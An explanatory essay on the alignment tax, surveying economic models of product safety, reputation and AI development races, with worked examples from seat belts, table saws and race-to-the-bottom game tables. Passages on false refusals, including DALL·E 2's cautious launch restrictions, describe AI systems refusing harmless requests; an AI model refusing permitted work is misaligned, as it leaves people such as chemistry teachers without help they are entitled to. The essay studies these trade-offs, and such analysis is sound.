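# When Safety Costs Performance: How Buyers, Firms and Regulators Have Responded, and What That Implies for AI

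## What it means for a safety measure to cost performance

Some safety measures make a product slower, weaker or more annoying to use, or delay its release. New American cars of the 1974 model year, for example, had a device that kept them from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts, or at least pulled them out. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), belt use rose, but many owners disconnected the device, and Congress soon barred the regulator from requiring it.

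Similar trade-offs have come up with exhaust controls, computer processors, medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. AI developers now face them when they train systems to refuse certain requests, screen their outputs and test them before release. People disagree about how markets respond to such measures. Some expect customers to reward safety, because nobody wants a product that hurts them. Others expect competition to reduce safety, because a firm that doesn't spend money on it can undersell its rivals. An older worry is that regulators can require safety measures that cost more than they save.

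### The alignment tax

AI researchers call this kind of cost the alignment tax, or safety tax. They call a system aligned when it reliably does what its developers and users intend, and the tax is the extra cost of such a system compared with one built without the effort to align it. That cost includes money, staff time, computation, delay and lost capability.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher. Christiano described a person who wants an AI to be both competent and robustly trying to do what they want, and who may have to give up some of one to get the other. The tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

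Yudkowsky (2017) had already written about one part of that cost, development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he argued that aligning an advanced AI means extra code and testing, and that a careful team cannot always do things the fastest way. He proposed that such a team would need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a team cutting every corner, even with the same ideas and similar computers. He supported this mostly by analogy, noting that engineers test a space probe far more heavily when nobody can repair it after launch. This is a reasonable guess from engineering in general, but he had no measurements of AI projects to support it.

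Christiano himself used the term fairly narrowly. In *AI alignment landscape*, the post where he shared the talk's overview slide, the tax applies to alignment work, which a developer might be tempted to skip, and not to competence. A system that is trying to book the right flight and gets the date wrong has a competence problem, and any developer will spend money on fixing it because customers want it fixed.

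Later writers have extended the term to cover safeguards, meaning any measure that limits what an AI system will do or who may use it. A chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a lock is not doing what the user intended, so its refusal is hard to call alignment in Christiano's sense. The wider usage is still better for comparing AI with cars or medicines, because buyers notice lost performance whether it comes from alignment or from a safeguard.

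*What is an alignment tax*, an explanatory page for newcomers, describes two extremes for the size of the tax. With no tax, aligning a system sacrifices nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a total tax, an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computation or be completely useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the page, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

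In that middle ground, Christiano saw two possible responses. One is to pay the tax by persuading companies and governments to accept the extra cost, or by helping them agree to accept it together, which is largely a job for policy. The other is to reduce the tax, which is technical work. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, covers two ways of doing this. Researchers can advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align, or they can find ways to turn existing algorithms into aligned versions that perform about as well. The two responses can substitute for each other because a developer will build the aligned version if the tax is smaller than what the developer is prepared to pay, whether the tax fell or the developer became willing to pay more.

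### Three kinds of tax, and a way to measure one of them

By January 2023 Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, had sorted the costs of alignment into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment: researchers' time, computation, and wages for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a trained model to one aligned well enough to release.

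Leike defined the performance tax separately for each capability. Developers first train a language model on a great deal of text (pretraining) and then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harm (fine-tuning). If the fine-tuned model scores lower at translation than the pretrained one, there is a performance tax on translation, though there may be none on arithmetic.

A drop in a test score is hard to compare with anything else, so Leike suggested converting it into computation. Suppose the aligned model can regain the old score by using more computation at the time of use, for instance by writing several answers and keeping the best. The tax is that extra computation as a percentage of what the model used before.

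Leike gave two examples. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one answer on the rest, he put the tax at 40%, multiplying four by 10%. The second figure should be 30%, because the model would have written one of those four answers anyway and only three are extra. Calculating the first example the way Leike calculated the second would give 200% instead of 100%. In general, if the model writes *n* answers on a share *p* of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is *p* × (*n* − 1).

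The slip matters little. A more serious limit is that the measure only works where extra computation can restore the lost performance. If a developer has trained a model to refuse a whole class of requests, a hundred more attempts may produce a hundred more refusals. The formula also leaves out the work of picking the best answer, which can be easy for an arithmetic problem but laborious for a legal brief.

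The size of an alignment tax also depends on what the aligned model is compared with. A 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that the tax can be below zero because alignment work can make a system more capable. Leike had also allowed for this. He reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size. One commenter on the essay replied that the cost of running safety measures is always above zero, and that people commonly experience refusals as a lack of capability. The commenter expected users to find a model more capable still if developers trained it only to be helpful, and not to be harmless.

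These positions are less opposed than they look, because they use different baselines. Fine-tuning is plainly an improvement over a raw pretrained model, which is awkward to use for almost anything, and a developer would do it for commercial reasons alone. But the tax is probably positive when the comparison is with a model that has equally good training in helpfulness and no restrictions. Leike himself noted that the preference for InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions. The second baseline is the one that matters for competition, since a rival that wanted to skip safety would hardly go back to selling raw models.

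Leike observed that most of the work of aligning a language model costs about the same whether the model is large or small. This development tax is closer to a fixed cost, so it shrinks as a share of the budget when models get more expensive, whereas a performance tax of the kind he measured recurs every time somebody uses the product.

Delay comes from doing the steps in sequence. The developer collects prompts and sample answers, fine-tunes the model on them, has people compare its outputs, trains a second model to predict those comparisons, uses the second model to train the first further, and then has people evaluate the result. Most of these steps need some repetition and debugging. The process took OpenAI about nine months with GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote, because staff could reuse data and code. He warned against assuming that the time would keep falling, because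 once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old steps will no longer be enough and developers will have to build new ones.

A large percentage tax can also be a small burden if it applies to a small base. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose the computation for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. If using a safe research system carries a tax of 1,000%, the research would instead cost 11% as much as developing the next system. That may well be affordable, and no customer is comparing the research system with a rival's. Leike adds the condition that the next generation must not carry a much higher performance tax than the current one, or the costs will compound.

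### Added cost and lost function

A steel beam inside a car door costs money and adds a little weight, but most drivers never notice it. A device that caps the car's speed may cost less, but unlike the beam, it reduces what the car can do, and the driver notices this on every open road.

People respond differently to added cost and lost function. A buyer can refuse to pay for an added cost, but once the beam is in the door, the owner has no reason to take it out. Lost function gives the owner a reason to disable or bypass the measure to get the performance back. With the seat belt interlock, for example, a driver could not even idle the engine without a belt on.

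AI safety measures include both types. A developer that runs a second model to check each answer mostly adds cost, though users will notice if the check is slow. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about explosives removes a function, and chemistry teachers are among the users who lose it. Refusing a harmless request is called a false refusal. Leike counted this kind of loss as a performance tax, citing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious restrictions at launch made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

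Three ideas from economics help explain why buyers may not choose a measure of either type even when it is worth having. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give up, in money or performance, to get a feature. A parent who would pay $30 more for a stair gate that a toddler cannot open, but not $40, has a willingness to pay between $30 and $40. The same parent may also give up some convenience by accepting a latch that takes two hands, and that counts as willingness to pay too.

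An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. A motorcycle's muffler can take a little power from the engine, and the people who live along the road benefit from the quiet. Riders who think only of themselves will fit fewer mufflers than the neighbourhood would like, no matter how cheap mufflers become.

Hidden quality is quality that buyers cannot check. Diners, for example, cannot see how cold a restaurant keeps its chicken. A restaurant that buys a better refrigerator will struggle to charge for it unless an inspector posts a grade on the door or the owner has a reputation to lose. So a safety measure can go unbought even when its tax is small, if its benefits go to strangers or nobody can tell that it is there.

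### Four questions for comparing cases

Stair gates, aircraft and chatbots have little in common, and an analogy between them can easily mislead. The answers to four questions do most to decide whether experience with one product carries over to another:

1. Can buyers see the safety?
2. Whom does a failure harm?
3. How soon does failure show?
4. Do all rivals bear the same cost?

A firm can sell safety when buyers can see it. AI users can see the drawbacks of a safety measure more easily than its benefits. They notice a refusal at once, but have no practical way of knowing how the same model would respond to a stranger asking for help with a weapon.

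Buyers have a reason to choose safer products when a failure would hurt them, which reduces the need for regulation. If a failure would hurt bystanders instead, even a perfectly informed buyer may choose the more dangerous product. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Bad medical advice harms the person who asked for it, while help with a cyberattack harms somebody who may never have used the product.

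A firm and its customers soon learn that it has been careless if failures come quickly and often. But when failures are rare or slow to appear, a firm can cut its safety margin, the protection beyond what normal operation requires, and see only savings for years. A good record over that period is weak evidence that the cut was safe.

Finally, a firm that alone bears the cost of a safety measure loses customers to its rivals. If every competitor bears it, the product's price rises across the market instead. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a developer whose rivals did not face it, particularly where customers reach the model through an API, a connection from their own software, because they can then easily switch supplier. A rule would remove that disadvantage among the developers it covered, but it might not cover developers abroad, and it would be hard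 to enforce on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Users may also reject a measure that applies to every firm. The 1974 rule covered new cars from every carmaker selling in the United States, and drivers responded by disconnecting the interlocks.

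## The case that the market rewards safety

The drivers who disconnected their interlocks objected to a car that would not start, but most would presumably still have paid something for a lower chance of dying in it. Economists who expect markets to supply safety start from that willingness to pay. Accidents can cause financial loss, injury or death, so a sensible buyer weighs that risk along with the price.

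### Buyers who count the cost of accidents

Walter Oi argued in *The Economics of Product Safety* (1973) that demand for a risky product depends on its full price, which is the shop price plus the buyer's expected damage from accidents. Suppose a table saw costs $100 and injures three buyers in a thousand, and an injury costs the victim $10,000. The expected damage is $30, so the full price is $130. A rival saw with a blade guard costs $115 and injures one buyer in a thousand, so its full price is $125. Informed buyers will choose the guarded saw, and the maker of the other saw can win them back only by cutting its price below $95.

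Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey of the field, writes the full price as

P = p + s + r(s)L

Here p is the cost of making the product without safety measures, s is the spending on safety per unit, r(s) is the chance of injury at that level of spending, and L is the loss from an injury. Competing sellers choose the s that makes P smallest, so they add safety until the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected injury losses. Buyers want them to stop there because further safety measures would add more to the price than they save. For example, if a second guard added $15 to the saw's price and cut the chance of injury from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, it would save the buyer only $5 in expected losses.

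This result holds even without competition. A monopolist with informed customers earns the most by making the saw as safe as a competitive firm would and overcharging for it. If it skimps on safety, each dollar it saves lowers what customers will pay by more than a dollar.

When buyers are fully informed, it also makes no difference whether the buyer or the seller pays for injuries, because a seller who has to pay adds the expected cost of injuries to the price. Oi was writing after the US National Commission on Product Safety had reported that Americans faced many unreasonably hazardous products. He argued that economic theory does not support the view, held by many at the time, that making sellers liable would discourage riskier products. Under fairly plausible conditions, he wrote, seller liability could increase the output of riskier grades.

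This case depends on what buyers know. Goldberg (1974) objected in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information* that product safety is only a problem where buyers are poorly informed, so a model of fully informed buyers is a suspect guide to policy. Oi (1974) replied in *The Economics of Product Safety* that policy should still aim to minimise the sum of accident and prevention costs, and that Goldberg had largely ignored this goal. Oi was probably right about the goal, but that does not show that poorly informed buyers will reach it without help.

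In *Safety at Any Price?* (1977), Oi granted part of the objection. He still held that sellers of more hazardous cutting tools have to accept lower prices and that employers have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs, but he conceded that there was some evidence that people underestimate risks, especially very small ones. He thought most of this evidence was anecdotal, and cited a survey in which workers ranked industries by danger in much the same order as the official injury statistics. The survey is weaker support than it sounds, because a worker can know that logging is more dangerous than office work without knowing which of two saws is safer, or by how much. Someone deciding whether to pay $300 for an air bag (Oi's own example) needs to know how much safer it would make the car.

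Geistfeld shows that when buyers misjudge the risk, the seller adds safety until the last dollar spent on it lowers the buyer's *estimate* of injury costs by a dollar. If buyers think the two saws are equally dangerous, nobody pays the extra $15 and the guard disappears from the market. Insurance can have the same effect even when buyers know the risks. If a health insurer covers the injury and charges the same premium whichever saw its customer owns, the customer has less reason to pay for the guard.

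Markets have some remedies for poor information. A seller may not be able to tell careful buyers from careless ones, so if enough buyers do their research, the rest get the safer product too. A warranty that covers every injury would help even a buyer who knows nothing, because the seller would have to include the expected damage in the price. The saw with the lowest price would then also be the cheapest once injuries are counted. Neither remedy does much for bystanders. Oi accepted that a pulp mill and its workers cannot resolve the mill's pollution between themselves, because it also harms people living downriver.

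### Reputation, and what it costs to keep

Buyers who cannot judge safety before they buy can still punish a firm afterwards by shopping elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise of quality, that managers cared only about money, and that a cheated buyer would immediately tell every other buyer at no cost.

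Even perfect word of mouth among buyers is not enough to keep a firm honest. In a fully competitive market the price just covers the cost of production, so a firm makes no extra profit on future sales that it would lose if its customers left, and it may as well cheat once and close. It will stay honest only if buyers pay a price above cost and it values the future profit more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money".

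The theory explains some otherwise puzzling spending. High profits attract new firms, but they cannot win customers by cutting prices, because buyers would take a low price as a sign that the firm meant to cheat. So they compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a lavish shopfront or a celebrity endorsement. Buyers can infer from this spending that the firm has a lot to lose, even if its advertisements contain no information about the product.

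Carl Shapiro worked out how large the extra payment has to be. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) is the published version, and the derivation here follows his working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980). In the model, a firm sells one unit per period at a profit margin of m. By secretly cutting safety, it can save D per unit. Buyers find out after n periods and never come back. At an interest rate of r, a dollar received t periods from now is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ today.

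Cutting safety brings in an extra D in each of the first n periods. In today's money those gains are worth

D × [(1 + r)/r] × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

It also costs the firm its margin m in every later period, and that loss is worth

m × [(1 + r)/r] × (1 + r)⁻ⁿ

The firm stays safe if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling the common factor and rearranging gives

m ≥ D × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1]

Suppose D is $2, r is 10% and a period is a year. If buyers find out after one year, the firm needs a margin of only $0.20. At 10% interest, $0.20 a year forever is worth $2, which is what the firm would gain by cheating. If buyers take ten years, the margin has to be about $3.19, which is more than the safety measure costs. If they take twenty, it has to be about $11.45.

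Reputation protects buyers for a small price premium when failures show up quickly, but for a large one, or not at all, when failures take a decade to appear. If the going price does not include the margin needed to make safety worthwhile for the firm, the firm will cut safety. Buyers who understand this will refuse to pay extra for promises of safety, and the safer product will not be sold. The required margin also rises with the interest rate. A company short of cash might have to borrow at 50%, and it would then need a margin of $1 even if buyers discovered the cut in safety after only a year.

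When failures are rare, buyers may never notice that a firm has cut safety. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase. If buyers have a fixed chance of noticing in each period, the required margin is D × r divided by that chance. With the same $2 saving and 10% interest, a 1% chance per year requires a margin of $20, ten times what the firm saves by cheating.

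An accident also doesn't by itself show that a product is unsafe, since safe products have accidents too. Geistfeld gives the example of a defect that raises the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An individual owner could use the product for a lifetime and learn almost nothing about the defect. Across a million owners, though, it would raise the number of injuries from about 100 to about 200, which somebody who collected the reports could see. The reputation argument is therefore much stronger where a regulator, an insurer or a magazine pools buyers' experience than where each buyer relies on their own.

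Klein and Leffler list further conditions. Buyers have to know which firm made the product, or a careless firm will damage the whole industry's reputation and bear only a fraction of the loss. There must also be no known final period, because a firm that is certain to close next year has no later sales to protect, and no profit margin will deter it from cheating. A firm with many products has more to lose if customers who are cheated on one of them abandon the rest.

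Reputation and regulation can also work together. A minimum standard limits how far a firm can cut quality, which makes D smaller. If a standard reduced the possible saving from $2 to $1, every margin in the example would fall by half and careful buyers would pay less for the same assurance. Buyers who wanted the cheap version that the standard removed would lose. Klein and Leffler accept that government standards may be the cheaper solution where contracts are hard to write and cheating is very profitable. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, also found that reputation has limits, because it rewards quality only after a delay. A seller who chooses quality once and for all will therefore choose a lower level than it would if buyers were informed.

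### Competition among firms that use AI

These theories treat the seller as a single firm, but many people use AI through a company that has bought access to another company's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a mathematical version of this supply chain, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer service chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

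The game has four stages. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit is

c = a + b/Nᵝ, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ

N is the effective amount of safety data, k is the number of examples the agency collects, and n is the number the provider collects. a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from poor safety training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The provider's examples are less relevant to travel bookings, so the exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces their value. If ρ is 0.5, then 9,999 of the provider's examples are worth as much as 100 of the agency's own.

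Tsoy finds that competing agencies invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise total industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so most of its gain is their loss. With four agencies, a service similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, his formulas imply that the amount of effective safety data each agency aims for is about 41% higher than under coordination.

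In the same example, going from two agencies to four lowers each agency's target by about an eighth, because each one earns less and has less reason to invest. That comparison therefore does not show that more competitors mean more safety. Having many clients can push the target up, because more customers benefit from the provider's safety work.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays the full cost of its safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The agencies would together pay more, but each bargains alone. If the provider captures half the benefit through a subscription fee and ρ is 0.5, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If the agencies also do their own safety training, they make up the difference, so the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe. Users are exposed to the shortfall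 when the agencies leave all safety training to the provider.

This result is theoretical and uses no data from real firms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less common with more data. In the base case, the provider is not liable for accidents and its reputation does not suffer from them. In an appendix, he relaxes these assumptions and finds that moving some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider does not change safety, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it may reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

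A more basic limit for understanding the alignment tax is that Tsoy assumes extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, because the term a already includes the best balance between safety and usefulness. The result therefore applies to safety as an added cost, but not to what competing firms do when a safeguard removes a function that customers want. Harm to outsiders also affects the agencies' choices only if it leads to a fine or damages their reputation.

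### When safety is part of the product

A more optimistic argument is that much of AI safety needs no margin or penalty, because customers are already asking for it. A scientist who uses an AI research assistant wants its citations to be real, so making the assistant more truthful improves both its alignment and the developer's sales. Some writers call this an alignment windfall, meaning work that a company expects both to help align advanced AI and to raise its profits within about a year. Tools that show how a model reaches its answers could be another, since engineers would use them to find ordinary bugs.

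If windfalls are common, the alignment tax could be zero or negative over a wide range of work. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge, and that policymakers and investors are wrong to associate safety only with delay and lost market share. But solar power became cheap after governments had subsidised it for decades, so it is a poor example of firms doing the necessary research unprompted.

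Alignment researchers seem to think that alignment and capabilities work can overlap. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive. But someone can believe that the two sometimes go together without believing that safety pays for itself overall.

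A commenter on that essay explained how the same technique can do both. A developer can program an AI agent to think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether the action is ethical takes slightly longer, which is a small positive tax. A firm competing for customers has a strong incentive to build the first check but could still leave out the second.

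The main weakness of the argument from windfalls is that competition will take care of only the safety that makes the product better for the person paying. Other kinds of safety, such as refusing to help a paying customer attack a stranger's computer, need another source of support. Models of AI races are based on the assumption that developers will trade these other kinds away.

Evidence from AI companies is suggestive at best. A Fortune profile of the AI developer Anthropic has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", and the company has done well with business customers, who have reputations to protect. But those customers were also buying a capable model, and it is impossible to tell from sales figures alone how much safety mattered to them. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted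 that balancing safety with commercial pressure is difficult.

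## The case that competition erodes safety

People who expect competition to erode safety start from precautions like these, which do little for the paying customer. A customer who wants a new model today will not welcome three more months of testing, and a rival may release one without the extra testing.

### Why the usual incentives may be weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that this could happen among AI developers, including OpenAI, where all three then worked. They accepted that buyers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. Drug companies, for instance, also want to reach the market quickly, but they are not in a general race to cut safety. They thought the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

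They gave several reasons to expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot check how safe a neural network is, and relying on accident records is a poor plan if the first accident may be catastrophic. The developer may not know the risk either, since nobody can test every possible input, and an overconfident developer will take too few precautions without realizing it.

Liability has gaps too. When a court uses a biased program to decide who stays in jail before trial, the program harms defendants, who did not buy it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are hard to trace to any one company. A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If it is worth $10 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $10 billion.

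Regulators could fill these gaps, but they need technical knowledge to write good rules, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily. In 2019 there was also very little law aimed at AI, though the European Union and California, among others, have since passed some. Askell and colleagues were most pessimistic about a case they treated as speculative, in which AI advances in sudden jumps. A developer might then gain an enormous lead before customers, courts or legislators could react.

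### A test that both developers would prefer to run

With weak incentives, even a single firm would provide too little safety. Competing firms also face what Askell and colleagues describe as a collective action problem, in which all the firms would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. A price war has the same structure, but customers benefit from lower prices and not from reduced safety.

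Suppose two developers are about to release similar models into a market worth $100 million in profit. A safety test would take three months. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that destroys the market for both firms, and a tested model has none. If both developers test or both skip the test, they split the market evenly. If only one skips it, that developer gets to market first and takes 70%. One developer's expected profits are then:

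| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | $50m | $27m |
| **Developer skips** | $63m | $40.5m |

Skipping the test pays better in both columns, so both developers skip it. The chance of no accident is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Each developer expects $40.5 million, less than the $50 million each would expect if both ran the test.

The result depends on the size of the risk. With these market shares, a developer does better to skip testing, whatever its rival does, if an untested model's chance of an accident is below about 29%. Above 40%, it does better to test either way. Between those levels, each developer does best by copying the other. At 30%, for example, a developer should test only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will.

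Askell and colleagues use the same kind of table to work out what makes cooperation easier. Let *p* be the chance that the rival tests. Call the developer's profit *a* if both test, *b* if only the developer tests, *c* if only the developer skips, and *d* if both skip. The developer will test if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

So five changes help:

- more trust that the rival will cooperate (higher *p*);
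- a larger gain when both cooperate (higher *a*);
- a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate (higher *b*);
- a smaller advantage from cheating a cooperative rival (lower *c*);
- a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (lower *d*).

At a 10% risk, trust alone would not get a firm to test, because skipping pays more even when the rival is certain to test. A $14 million fine for skipping would be enough, because it would lower *c* to $49 million and *d* to $26.5 million, and testing would then pay more in both columns.

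The table includes only the developers' own losses. If an accident would also do $1 billion of damage to other people, the 19% risk when both developers skip testing means $190 million of expected harm to outsiders. The developers have a commercial reason to agree to test, because an accident would ruin the market, and that agreement would protect outsiders too. If an accident harmed only outsiders, the developers would have no such reason.

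Real firms have more choices than testing or skipping tests, and may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond to what the other did last time. Askell and colleagues acknowledge all this. They say they don't find it realistic to treat companies as caring only about profit, but do so to study a bad case.

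### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled a starker situation, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so lowering *s* by 0.5 helps a team as much as raising *c* by 0.5. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

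A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At zero enmity a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

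Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

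with *s* never above 1. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams choose complete safety, three choose a safety level of two-thirds and four choose one-half. The risk of disaster goes from zero to 33% to 50%. Halving the enmity among the four teams brings it back to zero.

More information about capabilities raises the risk in this model. With two teams and the same values, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both know everything. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

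These results assume a single prize, a single decision, and some gain in speed from every skipped precaution. When *μ* is large enough for skill to outweigh that gain, the danger mostly disappears.

### Rivals who can respond

Knowledge about rivals has the opposite effect when firms can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can adjust their speed of development at every moment, from a complete stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a constant rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

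Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races gives up half of its 20% gain, so restraint costs it 10% a year. If both firms slow down, restraint costs each only 5%, because its rival's slower progress also hurts it less.

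Those two figures separate three outcomes, if the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. Below 5% a year, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would do better by racing. Above 10%, perpetual racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Between 5% and 10%, either restraint or racing can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in the middle range of the test example. If safety research moved at 80% of the firms' maximum speed, the two figures would fall to 2% and 4%, because restraint would slow the firms less.

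AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice for months that a company has sped up. By then the rival cannot catch up, even at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in the middle range survives only if this delay is short enough, and they suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten it.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model compete once and use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas these two firms can also use it to punish cheating. The two-firm case is probably closer to competition between AI companies, which release models every few months. But it also optimistically assumes that safety research advances however little the firms spend on it, that there are only two firms to watch, and that neither can win a final victory.

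### More firms, and the size of each incentive

*Racing to the Precipice* treated precautions as something a team could skip. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

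Once the number of competing firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing to reach AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls these conditions the "suicide region". Its proposed remedies include making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize.

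The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on the number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore make AGI less safe.

This argument depends on the assumption that spending on safety slows a firm down. Tsoy found that competing firms invest more in safety than coordinated ones, but in his model safety lowers a firm's own costs and there is no race to be first.

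Neither result shows how strong the pressure to race is compared with a firm's other reasons for hurrying. Gan (2026) tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three labs from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower usually reduces the danger, because safety research has more time to catch up.

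Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a reduction of 1% is about one percentage point of catastrophe probability when the total risk is small. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

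The first term is ordinary impatience, which at 3% a year comes to 0.25% for a month's delay. Labs bound by a common rule would have to weigh only this term against the danger. The second term is an externality. Each lab bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction, which adds 0.50%. The third term is the contest for the prize. Gan sets *π* at one-half and *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and this term adds 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule.

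In this scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Removing the contest alone cuts the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

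These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of *κ* that produces this result. The 7.5% is therefore whatever impatience and the externality leave unexplained. It supports the conditional claim that if labs are going that fast despite that much danger, something much stronger than impatience must be driving them.

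Gan also finds that if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and the others are free to respond, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the drop when the rule binds every lab. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs respond by going faster, so the chance falls from 75% to 66% rather than to the 63% it would reach at the old speed.

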